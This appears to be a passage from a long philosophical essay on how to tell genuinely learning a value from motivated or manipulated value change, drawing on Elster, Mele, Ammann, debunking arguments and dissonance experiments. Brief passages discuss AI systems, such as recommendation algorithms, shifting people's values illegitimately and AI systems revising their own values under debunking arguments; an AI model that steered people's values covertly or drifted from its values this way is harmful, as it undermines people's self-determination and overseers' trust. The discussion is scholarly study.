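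*Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer, 2005) describes and criticises another of Millgram's arguments, about desires that people adopt for their payoff. The argument assumes that desiring something partly involves thinking you should try to get it. His example is a pill that can produce any desire, which you take to satisfy Crisp's demon and his demand about the mud. The demon leaves you alone, but you now feel drawn to mud. You know that the feeling came from the pill and that mud is no use to you, so it would be silly to walk a mile to fetch some. Millgram holds that it would be irrational to act on whatever the pill produced, and that a feeling you can't treat as a reason to do anything isn't really a desire.

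Sydney Shoemaker replied that a person who could change his taste for broccoli at will could also change his desire to eat it. Shemmer thinks this example concedes too much to Millgram, because the new taste is what makes the new desire rational. He replies instead that nobody can say whether what the pill produces gives you a reason until they know what it is. If it is a real desire, it gives you a reason to fetch the mud, and if it isn't, the pill didn't work. People also buy expensive gadgets that they would think unworthy of wanting if they didn't already want them, and they don't find this irrational.

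The gadget example casts doubt on whether every desire needs the kind of support Millgram demands. His argument is more convincing for valuing, because someone who values a thing takes it to be worth caring about, and remembering a pill doesn't support that judgment. But the argument applies only to people who remember the pill. The recruit's colleague never noticed that promotion was shaping his devotion, so he can act on that devotion with a clear conscience.

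### Experiences that change the person who judges them

Michelle could judge the work with the tree by standards she mostly had before. Some experiences change the standards as well. *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire permanently with one painless bite. Your friends, whose interests and lives used to be like yours, have already done it. They all say they love it and urge you to join them.

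Paul argues that you can't decide whether to become a vampire in the usual way, by working out how good each outcome would be for you. You can't know what life as a vampire is like until you live it, and becoming one may also change what you care about. She thinks that real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier argued that the person before such a choice and the person after it have different personalities and different sets of reasons, so any advice arbitrarily favours one of them.

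Your friends' enthusiasm would be good evidence that becoming a vampire is good if the bite had not affected their judgement. But if the bite makes people love being vampires whatever the life is like, they would say the same things. Their approval would then be an effect of the bite and couldn't show that the change was good. The same applies if the members of version B say after the treatment that they are glad they took it.

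Paul suggests that you might choose rationally if you had a preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that this preference would be as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child, whereas people have particular reasons for doing one or the other. She prefers to look at the whole process by which someone becomes a parent or a citizen of another country. A couple who are thinking about having children can look after a niece for a week and notice what they enjoy and what they dread. Each step like this changes their values only slightly, and they can use those values to judge the next step.

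This seems a good reply for parenthood, at least until the child arrives, but it doesn't work for a bite, which changes a person suddenly. A slow change can still be as unreliable as a sudden one. In version C, the members took years to lose their concern, and each step seemed reasonable to people who had just taken the one before.

### Deliberation or conversion

Bernard Williams's account of reasons suggests a stricter requirement on the steps. He argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1980) that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from the motives she already has. David Velleman, in a passage that Phil Clark quotes, accepts that reasons must be able to engage a motive that someone has or could reach by sound deliberation. Williams understood both motives and deliberation generously. A person's motives include her loyalties, projects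 and habits of emotional response, and she may deliberate by vividly imagining what something would be like. But he thought there were limits, and illustrated them with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation would lead him from his present motives to enlisting, then on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says.

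Jane is a harder case for Williams than Owen is. She already has some interest in music, and a defender of his view could say that careful listening is a kind of imaginative exploration he allowed. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that this isn't enough, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so Jane's reasons can't be extrapolated from her current desires.

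John McDowell went further in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995). He asked why coming to see things rightly should require reasoning. Children acquire most of their values from their upbringing, without being argued into them. If an adult's upbringing went wrong, perhaps no argument could persuade him, and he would need something more like a conversion. On McDowell's view, the reasons this person sees after the conversion may have been reasons for him before it, even though he couldn't have reasoned his way to them.

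Williams replied that this makes a person's reasons depend too much on an ideal and too little on what he is like. A perfectly temperate man could safely do things that someone with poor self-control has good reason to avoid. McDowell could perhaps accept this example by saying that the ideal person would take the other's poor self-control into account. But this reply is about which actions a person has reason to do, and doesn't explain how to tell a good conversion from a bad one.

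McDowell's answer depends on whether the convert now sees things as they are. That is a reasonable test of a conversion to kindness if we already know that kindness is worth valuing. But a cruel man might join a sect that made him kind, and that would have made him crueller if its founder had preferred cruelty. His new value would be correct, even though the sect had installed it. McDowell describes conversion as an intelligible shift in a person's motives, which presumably excludes a change caused by a blow on the head, but the sect's methods may be intelligible too. Williams's requirement would exclude the sect if its methods weren't sound deliberation. It may also exclude much of what children learn, and adults who came to love a person or a landscape without deliberating.

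### Three marks of learning

These philosophers' examples suggest three signs that someone has learned a value, though none of the philosophers offers a checklist. The object she values can disappoint her, she can say more about it than she could before, and the motive that first got her interested no longer moves her.

An invented case of indoctrination shows how far these marks can be trusted. Tom, a lonely student, starts going to free suppers given by a group that reveres a poet. The poems are worthless, but the members are kind to him, hold classes, and praise him when he admires a line. After two years he loves the poems. The group's methods would have made him love any poems just as much, so the group has installed this value in him.

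Disappointment is central to Millgram's account. He thinks wanting something commits a person to expecting not to bitterly regret getting it. He describes Pat, a dancer who supported herself as a waitress. She began each new job with enthusiasm, soon hated it, and eventually noticed she was crying all the time. She decided waitressing was wrong for her and walked out of her last job before taking an order. Callard says aspirants knowingly risk disappointment too, and she herself left classics for philosophy.

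When a poem bores Tom, the older members tell him that he isn't ready for it. That alone doesn't show indoctrination, since Jane's teacher may rightly say the same about a difficult quartet. Callard's aspirants even pretend to themselves that they enjoy work they don't enjoy. So a learner can't treat every dull evening as evidence against the music. Enough boredom must count against it, though, and in Tom's group no amount counts against the poems. But a cleverer group could let its members dislike a few minor poems, so that Tom had some real disappointments to report while remaining just as loyal to the poet.

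Having more to say about a thing is a better mark for ruling out pills and bites. After a year of listening, Jane can hear a theme return in another key, and she can point it out to Brad, who doesn't care about music but can hear it too. After the treatment, the members of version B have nothing new to say about wild animals. But Tom can also talk about the poems for hours, and some of the patterns he has found are really there, so he could show them to Brad. The members of version C also have plenty to say about the animals. The mark shows that someone has paid attention to a thing, but people can pay close attention to something worthless, or notice only what supports the conclusion they prefer. The mark can also be missing when someone has learned a great deal, since a new parent may have little to say about why the baby matters.

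The last mark, that the learner stops needing the original reward, is the easiest to imitate. Jane eventually stops needing the chocolate and would go on listening if nobody graded her. But Tom would now give up the suppers before the poems too, and his group would have failed otherwise. People who want to indoctrinate others have good reason to produce values that outlast the rewards. A learner can also keep her first motive. Katsafanas may still like being outdoors, and that wouldn't make his love of running less genuine.

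It can also be hard to tell whether a motive has gone or is just satisfied. Tom no longer thinks about being lonely because he has friends, and in version C nobody thinks about the cost of feeding the animals because nobody pays it any more. If Tom's friends left and he kept reading the poems alone, that would show he no longer needed company to love the poems, but company could still be what first made him love them.

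## The view that the process of change matters more than the reason given

Tom shows nearly every sign of having learned to love the poems, but his group would have made him love any other poems just as much. Some philosophers conclude from cases like his that how a person acquired a new value matters more than the reasons she can give for it. They disagree about which ways of acquiring a value are bad.

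### Sour grapes and character planning

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, the political theorist Jon Elster called the fox's new preference *adaptive* because it had shifted to fit what the fox could get. He saw such preferences as a problem for utilitarianism. If justice consists in satisfying people's wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them.

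Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which a person knows what is out of reach and deliberately reshapes her desires to fit. One of his epigraphs is Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist fox would try to change his desire for the grapes while admitting that they were sweet. The members of version B did something similar when they took the treatment without denying that the wild animals suffered. The members of version C ended up with a convenient opinion of the animals, as the fox did of the grapes.

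The difference between sour grapes and character planning is surprisingly hard to define. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds several suggestions in Elster and rejects them all as they stand. Elster called sour grapes a "purely causal process", but character planning presumably has causes too. He also said that sour grapes happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry, which nobody thinks threatens our autonomy.

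Elster's most promising suggestion was that drives produce sour grapes, whereas in character planning people shape their desires in light of their preferences about what to desire. This fits Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's well-known theory that people are autonomous when they endorse their own desires on reflection. Marilyn Friedman described a case that challenges it. A woman who grew up believing that she should obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she suppressed her reluctance, she would bring her desires into line with her preference about what to desire, and Elster would have to call that character planning. But her upbringing may have brainwashed her into that preference, or she may have adapted it to a society with little room for independent women.

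Luc Bovens looked instead at the preferences a person ends up with, arguing in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that they are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. As Colburn explains it, the fox changes his ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. He still likes ripe fruit but rejects these ripe grapes. A character planner also adjusts her reasons, so a fox who did this might come to care less about sweetness in general.

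David Zimmerman objected that this focus on content misses some kinds of self-deception. One of his foxes persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. His preferences are coherent, but he is still fooling himself. The wild animal cases support Zimmerman's objection. The self-deceived community, C, has the more coherent outlook, so Bovens's criterion seems to group it with the planners and the open community with the fox.

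### Benefits that have to stay hidden

Colburn's own proposal concerns *covert influence*, which explains someone's commitment only as long as she doesn't know that it does. His example comes from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If one of them found out about the advertisements, she might think of other reasons to want some, or regard the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the advertisements would no longer fully explain a preference she sincerely held.

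An influence isn't covert just because it has gone unnoticed. Colburn imagines a woman gifted at both piano and genetics who goes into cancer research without ever explicitly comparing the two careers. She could explain her choice if someone asked, and it would still explain her choice after she gave it. Colburn thinks autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he thinks she has done that, unlike the cinema audience, who didn't decide for themselves about ice cream.

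On this account character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what she is doing and why, though the means she uses may be covert. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change his own preferences and asks an expert in covert techniques to change them. His decision to do so is still not covert, and neither was the decision to take the treatment in version B.

It follows that version B may be less troubling than C, even though it looks cruder. Relief and savings influenced both communities, but only in B were they openly discussed as reasons. A member of B who thought that relief didn't justify so much hunger could say so before anyone took the treatment. Her grandchildren could read the minutes, see that nobody had ever found the animals unworthy of concern, and reopen the programmes. In C, nobody weighed the burden against the hunger, because nobody thought the burden was affecting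 the outcome. The members of C have also lost more, since they have false or badly supported beliefs about the animals as well as no feeling for them.

The influence in C seems covert in Colburn's sense, since a member could hardly keep her view while saying that she held it because of the cost.

All this is about autonomy, though, and the people's frankness does nothing for the animals they abandoned. One might think it worse to walk away from suffering one knows about than to talk oneself out of believing in it. Zimmerman also worried about what he called *self-abnegation*, in which a person with very few options consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. A prisoner who trains himself to want nothing outside his cell has deceived nobody, but few people would call him a model of autonomy. Colburn answers that character planning *can* support autonomy, provided the person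 would approve, on reflection, of the character she is aiming at. Some members of B may have taken the treatment while despising the people they were about to become, in which case their openness wouldn't be enough.

### Sally and Chuck

The members of B at least agreed to the treatment. The philosopher Alfred Mele is known for cases in which nobody asks the person first. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* retells the most famous one. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but he wasn't wholehearted about it. He set out to become wholehearted, succeeded, and now kills people. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth, and her character rules out even a desire to hurt anyone seriously. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour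 George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

In a version of the story that Cyr (2018) uses in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, the woman also concludes that she "finally sees the light about morality". She now believes that weaklings designed morality for themselves.

Mele judges that Chuck is morally responsible for his killing and that Sally is not responsible for hers, although they have much the same values when they kill. In a reversed case, the psychologists give Chuck the kindness Sally used to have, and he spends the next day doing good. Mele thinks he deserves no credit for it. Wenzel shares both judgements in *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's 2019 book on such cases.

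Mele is arguing against Frankfurt, who held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, then for the purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Sally is wholeheartedly behind the murder, so Frankfurt's view implies that she is responsible for it. The same problem arises in a milder example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), in which manipulators make a student want to study. She is glad to have the desire, yet she doesn't appear to be responsible for it. Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could say that Sally doesn't really identify with her desire, because she isn't herself that day. But the only evidence that she isn't herself is what she was like the day before, so this reply depends on her history, which Frankfurt said doesn't matter.

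According to Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, a person isn't responsible for an action if three conditions all hold. First, for years her values ruled out even a desire to do it, and she was responsible for having those values. Second, recent manipulation suddenly transformed them, and she neither consented to the manipulation nor is responsible for it. Third, either any ability she still has to act otherwise depends on values the manipulators supplied, or her new values leave her unable to do anything else, much as Martin Luther supposedly said he could do no other.

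These conditions require only that a person *lack* a certain kind of past. Mele is reluctant to require any past at all because of Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence with beliefs and values and can give up any of them at once. He doesn't claim that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

### Whether everyone starts out like Sally

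Frankfurt's defenders have replies. De Marco and Cyr report Michael McKenna's point that new parents and religious converts sometimes change radically without having foreseen or controlled it. McKenna thinks these real cases come closest to giving intuitive support to the idea that a manipulated person could be responsible. Other philosophers suspect that our anger at the psychologists distorts our view of Sally. But in a variant with no psychologists, a freak electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way, and anyone who still thinks she isn't responsible can't be reacting to a manipulator.

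Cyr's defence of Frankfurt starts from a short story by Greg Egan. Brain damage has left its narrator, Mark, unable to feel pleasure for nearly two decades. A surgeon gives him an artificial network built from the records of 4,000 dead men, and software that lets him set his own preferences with a slider. He uses it to fall in love with a woman named Julia. He worries that the love is artificial, and Julia eventually does too. But he decides that everyone has to make a life out of what their ancestors and upbringing happened to leave them. Cyr agrees, arguing that nobody controlled the character they began with, so if people can ever become free, they must be able to act freely from a character they didn't control.

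That is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that people must have made their own characters. It is weaker against Mele's conditions, which don't apply to a small child because she has no long-standing values to overwrite. In *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), McKenna constructed a limited theory on which history matters, after years of defending the view that it doesn't, but he remained officially agnostic.

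The same disagreement appears in work on autonomy. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, notes that a number of philosophers think a person's autonomy depends on whether she was manipulated in certain ways in the past, and not just on her present state of mind. John Martin Fischer has suggested that Sally's case troubles us because she has lost her autonomy, though he thinks a person can be responsible without being autonomous.

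We can say whether Sally learned anything without settling who is right. A follower of Frankfurt could hold her fully responsible for the murder and still deny that she discovered something about morality overnight. The psychologists copied Chuck's values because they were Chuck's, and would have done so however good or bad they were. They also installed her feeling of having discovered a moral truth.

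Mele's conditions are also too narrow to settle the animal cases. The members of B consented, and nobody manipulated the members of C, who changed over years. A theory built around overnight surgery doesn't cover slow change that nobody directs, which is surely more common.

### Ammann on legitimate change

Nora Ammann's account covers slower changes. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she asks which ways of changing a person's values are *legitimate*. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where people apply it to procedures. An election, for example, can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Similarly, she thinks we can object to how someone came to love something without objecting to their loving it.

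Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert that his friend adores, but has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. According to Ammann, the main difference is self-determination. Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas the cult took this ability from Elsa by exploiting her psychology.

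Ammann adds the case of Finley, who had no view about jazz until a recommendation algorithm started showing videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed. No one coerced Finley, but Finley had no prior inkling to follow either, and the company designed the algorithm mainly to make money. Ammann treats the change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and concedes that self-determination can't be all that makes a value change legitimate.

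Her main concern is artificial intelligence, which she argues could both change people's values illegitimately and prevent legitimate changes. Finley's case shows how the first might happen. To explain the second, she draws on *value collapse*, an idea from C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher of games. When people put a value into explicit and simplified terms, they attend to what the terms capture and stop noticing the rest. A school that focuses on grade averages, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. People normally correct such mistakes, but only if they notice them. Ammann imagines an AI that screens job applications by a firm's stated criteria. A human screener might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing, whereas the AI would just reject that applicant more reliably. An assistant that chose George's hobbies to suit his existing tastes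 might likewise keep him from finding out that he could love something else.

Readers raised two objections. The first was that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. If you would endorse the change now, and would also endorse it if you knew much more, it shouldn't matter that you couldn't turn back. Ammann agreed that this objection had force, but she doubted that there is a single better-informed version of each person to consult, and she didn't see how anyone could find out in practice what that version would accept. The second was that her standard would normally rule out pressing a button that would turn everyone in the world against war. Ammann admitted this, but she thinks that giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

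The other reader denied that there is a problem, because people don't want their most basic values to change at all, and only the means of serving those values should be open to revision. But the reader conceded that real people don't sharply distinguish their basic values from the means of serving them, and are confused about what they value. Daniel, for example, didn't come to jazz as a better means to something he already had in mind.

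Whether a person controlled her own change tells us more about whether anyone wronged her than about whether she learned. The recruit who set out to become devoted to her firm to win promotion was in charge throughout and could have stopped at any time. Her change was about as legitimate as Daniel's, yet she would have become devoted to any firm she joined. Version C raises a different problem for the account, because its members could have changed course on any day of those years but never saw a reason to. Ammann's remarks about noticing mistakes suggest she might reply that people who question only the arguments they dislike have lost the ability to correct their course, even if nobody took it from them.

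### Approval after the change

Ammann judges the process partly because she thinks it is unclear what standard anyone could use to judge the result. A change of values changes the standard too. This is why the approval of Paul's vampires was poor evidence that being bitten is good. Similarly, if the demon stopped threatening people and altered their minds directly, they would admire him and pity everyone who didn't, but their admiration would be poor evidence that he deserved it.

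Approval supports the claim that a change was for the better only to the extent that people would be more likely to approve of a good change than of a bad one. In symbols, what matters is the ratio

P(approval | the change was good) / P(approval | the change was bad).

If the demon's work makes approval certain in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the testimonials should not change one's confidence. Mark's first days with his new network illustrate this. He listened to music of every kind and quality, rated all of it at least 18 out of 20, and rightly worried. He would have given any music a score that high, so his scores were no evidence of its quality.

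Most changes bias people only partly. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of approving of a change afterwards if it was good, and a 60 per cent chance if it was bad. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the change was good should become 60 per cent confident on hearing one person approve. If she hears regret instead, her confidence should fall to 20 per cent, because regret is four times as likely after a bad change as after a good one. So when a change biases people towards approving of it, the few who regret it deserve more attention than the many who don't.

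A person's later approval of a change carries more weight if the change didn't alter the standards they judge it by. Someone who has learned to swim is a fair judge of whether it was worth the trouble. The members of B are not fair judges of their treatment, because it removed the concern that had counted against it.

People's earlier selves are not a reliable guide either, because they judge by their earlier values, which may be the ones that need correcting. The old Sally would have been right to be horrified by what she was about to become, but a slave owner might have been just as horrified to hear that he would one day free his slaves and beg their pardon. One can still ask whether the process of change would have produced the same approval for something worthless. This is a question about causes, so outsiders can sometimes investigate it.

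### When an unflattering origin counts against a value

Philosophers call an explanation *debunking* if it undermines a belief or value by showing where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a case inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because what produced it had no connection with where baobabs grow.

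Sharon Street argued in 2006 that we are in a similar position with our values. Natural selection has largely shaped them, and there is no reason to think that knowing what is valuable would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who doted on their children presumably left more descendants than parents who didn't, and would have done so whether or not the children deserved special devotion. If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, it would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to it.

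Street gives up the supposition rather than conclude that nothing matters. She holds that moral facts depend on people's attitudes and are whatever a certain procedure would construct from them. Dale and Saad describe a simple version, on which a moral view is correct if it would survive reflection under full information. A person can still be wrong on such an account. For example, she might believe that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief if she knew more about its evolutionary history.

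If merit is independent of us, Street's argument may imply that nobody has ever learned a value, since no process that shaped our values was responding to merit. If merit instead depends on what people would accept on full reflection, version A, where the members discovered that the animals felt nothing, can still count as learning, and version C still can't. But the procedure in her theory has to start from someone's attitudes, and if the demon has already altered everyone's, the result may well be that he is admirable. A constructivist could insist on starting from the attitudes people had before he altered them, but she would need a reason to prefer those, and calling them uncorrupted would assume what she has to show.

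Arguments that debunk all values at once may also prove too much. Dale and Saad suggest that it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe. Narrower debunking arguments are easier to take seriously. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet has argued that it undercuts our preference for our own species.

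Jaquet's argument would be awkward for the members of C, whose indifference to wild animals may come partly from that preference. But they could reply with a similar argument, that tenderness towards wide-eyed young animals is just parental feeling directed at the wrong object. This argument isn't silly, but they would welcome it because it supports the view they prefer. People can accept a debunking explanation when it suits them and pick it apart when it doesn't, as they can with other arguments. Anyone who uses one against a value she would like to lose ought to try it on the value that would replace it.

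Dale and Saad worry about a version of this problem in AI systems, which might also revise their values when they encounter such arguments. Developers could train a system to give up prejudice in favour of one's own species on the ground that it springs from tribal instincts. The system might then also stop treating friends and family as important, since that attitude has similar roots. Dale and Saad don't think developers could avoid the problem by keeping the arguments from the system.

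Some philosophers reject the whole approach as an instance of the *genetic fallacy*, which confuses where something came from with whether it is justified. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, replies that arguing from origins is fallacious only when the facts about origins are irrelevant. He thinks the history of a practice or value can give people a reason to keep it, as Williams hoped to show for truthfulness, or a reason to abandon it. Often it gives neither. If you love jazz because your sister happened to own the records, you might easily have loved something else, but that is no objection to jazz. Queloz holds that contingency becomes a problem when people base something's authority on how it arose and their claim is incompatible with what happened. The Catholic clergy, for example, trace their authority through an unbroken succession of bishops back to the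 Apostles, so evidence of a break would count against that authority.

The members of C make a claim of this kind. If a visitor asked why they were so sure that wild animals don't warrant concern, they would probably say that they had debated the matter freely for years and that the case for concern had lost. But the burden of caring biased the debate their confidence rests on. Once they know this, they can no longer cite the debate as evidence, though they may still be right about the animals. In version B, nobody claims to have learned anything from the treatment, so its history doesn't undermine any evidence the members were relying on.

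Whether a person's history counts against what he says depends on what he uses it to support. If the recruit's colleague says only that he has become fond of his firm, learning that his promotions had a lot to do with it doesn't undermine his claim. But if he says that the firm makes the best products in the industry, and that he should know after all these years, he is offering his own judgement as evidence, and the promotions are a good reason to discount it. He would do better to ask someone the firm passed over, and to allow for her incentives too.

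## Evidence on whether people can tell learning from motivated change

The *incentive test* is to consider whether the same change would have happened if the rewards for it had been absent or reversed. The recruit's colleague can't relive his career without the promotions to find out how they affected his opinion of his firm's products, but he could ask someone the firm passed over as a rough substitute. Psychologists and economists can run a version of this test on groups by randomly assigning people to different incentives and seeing whether their opinions differ. Most such experiments take about an hour and measure opinions or choices, not what people value over years. But they can show whether an incentive changed people's minds, and sometimes whether those people knew it.

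### Paying students to praise a dull task

The best-known experiment found that a small payment changed opinions more than a large one. In Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), male Stanford students spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools and another half-hour repeatedly giving each of 48 pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an undergraduate working for him, that the tasks had been fun. He did not ask a control group to do this. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in, and who was supposedly working on a separate survey, asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

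The control group's average was −0.45, compared with −0.05 for students who had lied for $20 and +1.35 for those who had lied for $1. This pattern was predicted by Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, according to which people are uncomfortable when two things they know about themselves don't fit together, so they try to reduce the discomfort. A student who lied for $20 can explain the lie by the money, while one who lied for $1 has less of an excuse but can feel better by deciding that the tasks were quite interesting.

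Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations to check whether the $1 students had persuaded themselves by trying harder to be convincing. Raters who didn't know how much each student was paid judged the $20 students slightly more persuasive, if anything.

If the theory is right, the size of a reward doesn't reliably predict its effect on someone's opinions. A man paid a fortune to praise a product may still privately think it's rubbish, while a colleague who praises it for a free lunch may come to believe what he says.

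The evidence for this is thin, though, because each group had only 20 students. Heino (2016), in *The legacy of social psychology*, calculates that an experiment this size had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a huge effect, of 0.9 standard deviations, and only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.64, which is still large. He estimates that the result should raise a neutral observer's confidence that the effect is real from 50 to about 75 per cent. His calculation uses the difference between the $1 group and the control group. The difference between the $1 and $20 groups, which matters more to the theory, was slightly weaker.

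Heino also found that a quarter of the averages in the main table are arithmetically impossible. For example, the control group's average rating for wanting to take part in a similar experiment is given as −0.62, but twenty whole numbers can't average −0.62. He suspects careless reporting. The three averages for enjoyment are at least possible.

Another concern is that Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 of their 71 students, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. Such students were presumably among the least likely to persuade themselves that turning pegs was fun, so excluding them may have raised the group's average.

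### A replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. The idea was much the same, since people who felt free to refuse would have less of an excuse for what they had written or said. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on 4,898 students in 19 countries. In nearly every laboratory, the experimenters asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, which hardly any of them wanted. They told one group to begin and reminded another that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you". A third group got the same reminder but wrote about other policies that the university might look into.

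The reminder made students feel freer, as intended. Those who heard it before writing in favour of the increase rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9, against 4.44 for those who were simply told to begin. But it made no detectable difference to their opinions. Most of the laboratories had also asked students for their views at least a week earlier. Since then, support for the policy had risen by 1.00 on a nine-point scale among students who got the reminder, 0.97 among those who wrote in favour without it, and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else.

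This casts doubt on the method that produced much of the later evidence for the theory. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the replication team, lists about a hundred earlier experiments that used this method. None averaged more than 70 participants per condition, whereas the replication averaged 1,274. The 1959 result isn't refuted, because the replication didn't vary the size of a reward.

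Defenders of the method reply that 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so the students who were simply told to begin may still have felt fairly free, and may have changed their minds for that reason. Sleegers and colleagues answer that in nine earlier studies the equivalent group gave even higher ratings, and the researchers still claimed to find the effect. Pauer and colleagues, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using each student's own rating of how free she felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told her. Among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer had changed their minds more. The theory predicts this result, but strong views could also explain it, because people who hold them might well feel less free when arguing against them and also be less likely to change their minds.

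Writing the arguments shifted opinions a little, whether or not students felt free to refuse. Students who wrote against their own views reported more discomfort and conflict, as the theory predicts. But among those who had been reminded that they could refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favourable to the increase, which is hard to reconcile with discomfort causing the change. A simpler explanation is that thinking up arguments for something makes it seem better.

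It is unclear whether that counts as learning. A student who had never wondered what her fees paid for may have thought of a good argument for raising them, in which case she changed her mind for the right kind of reason. But the experimenters chose which side she argued for, which makes her a little like the recruit who searched her firm's products for something to respect. It would help to know how she would have felt after five minutes of arguing for a cut.

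### Approval and moral outrage

People are rewarded for their moral opinions more often with approval than with money, and on social media researchers can count that approval in likes and shares. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. To identify tweets expressing moral outrage, they used a program trained on 26,000 hand-labelled examples.

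Users who got more approval than usual for their outrage one day expressed slightly more of it the next. If likes and shares doubled, the model predicted an increase of 2 to 3 per cent, after controlling for how much a person tweeted and for approval of their other tweets. This effect is small but might add up over years, and newer users responded more strongly. Users in more politically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, though they may have chosen those networks because they were already angry.

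The same researchers then ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it received. When outrage earned more likes, people learned to choose it. The second experiment was an incentive test, because it reversed the reward for half the participants. Neutral tweets earned them more likes, and they learned to choose those.

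However, the experimenters had told participants to collect as many likes as they could. Someone who posted an outraged tweet in round 25 had learned what her audience liked, but she may have thought no worse of anybody than she did in round 1. Brady and colleagues say that their conclusions concern only the expression of outrage, and that they couldn't measure the emotion. There is some reason to think the two differ. When Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, the users reported less outrage than readers had inferred.

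These findings are even further from showing a change in what people value. A man who tweets angrily about animal cruelty because it wins approval might never give up time or meat for animals. He might come to care eventually. Approval leads people to write more outraged messages, and the fees experiment suggests that writing in favour of something makes people slightly more favourable to it. But nobody in either project followed people long enough to find out whether writing for approval leads them to care.

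### Principles that depend on the victim's name

The demon's victim knows about the incentive, but in version C the burden of caring influenced the person without their noticing. The experiments most directly relevant to version C study motives people would disown. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm one person for a greater good, and 87 per cent said that race should not matter.

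They then gave 88 other students a version of the trolley problem in which someone pushes a large man into the path of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the man was named Tyrone Payton and that his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read that he was named Chip Ellsworth III and that his death saved members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Students rated the act and also general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principles behind it, when the victim was Chip. Students who were more conservative showed no reliable difference.

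A second version, with 176 people, used an overloaded lifeboat and changed only the name of the injured man thrown overboard. The pattern was the same. The researchers asked 80 of these people, recruited in a public place, whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 per cent said no.

Among 144 students asked about Iraq, conservatives were more willing to accept the foreseen deaths of civilians when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference this time.

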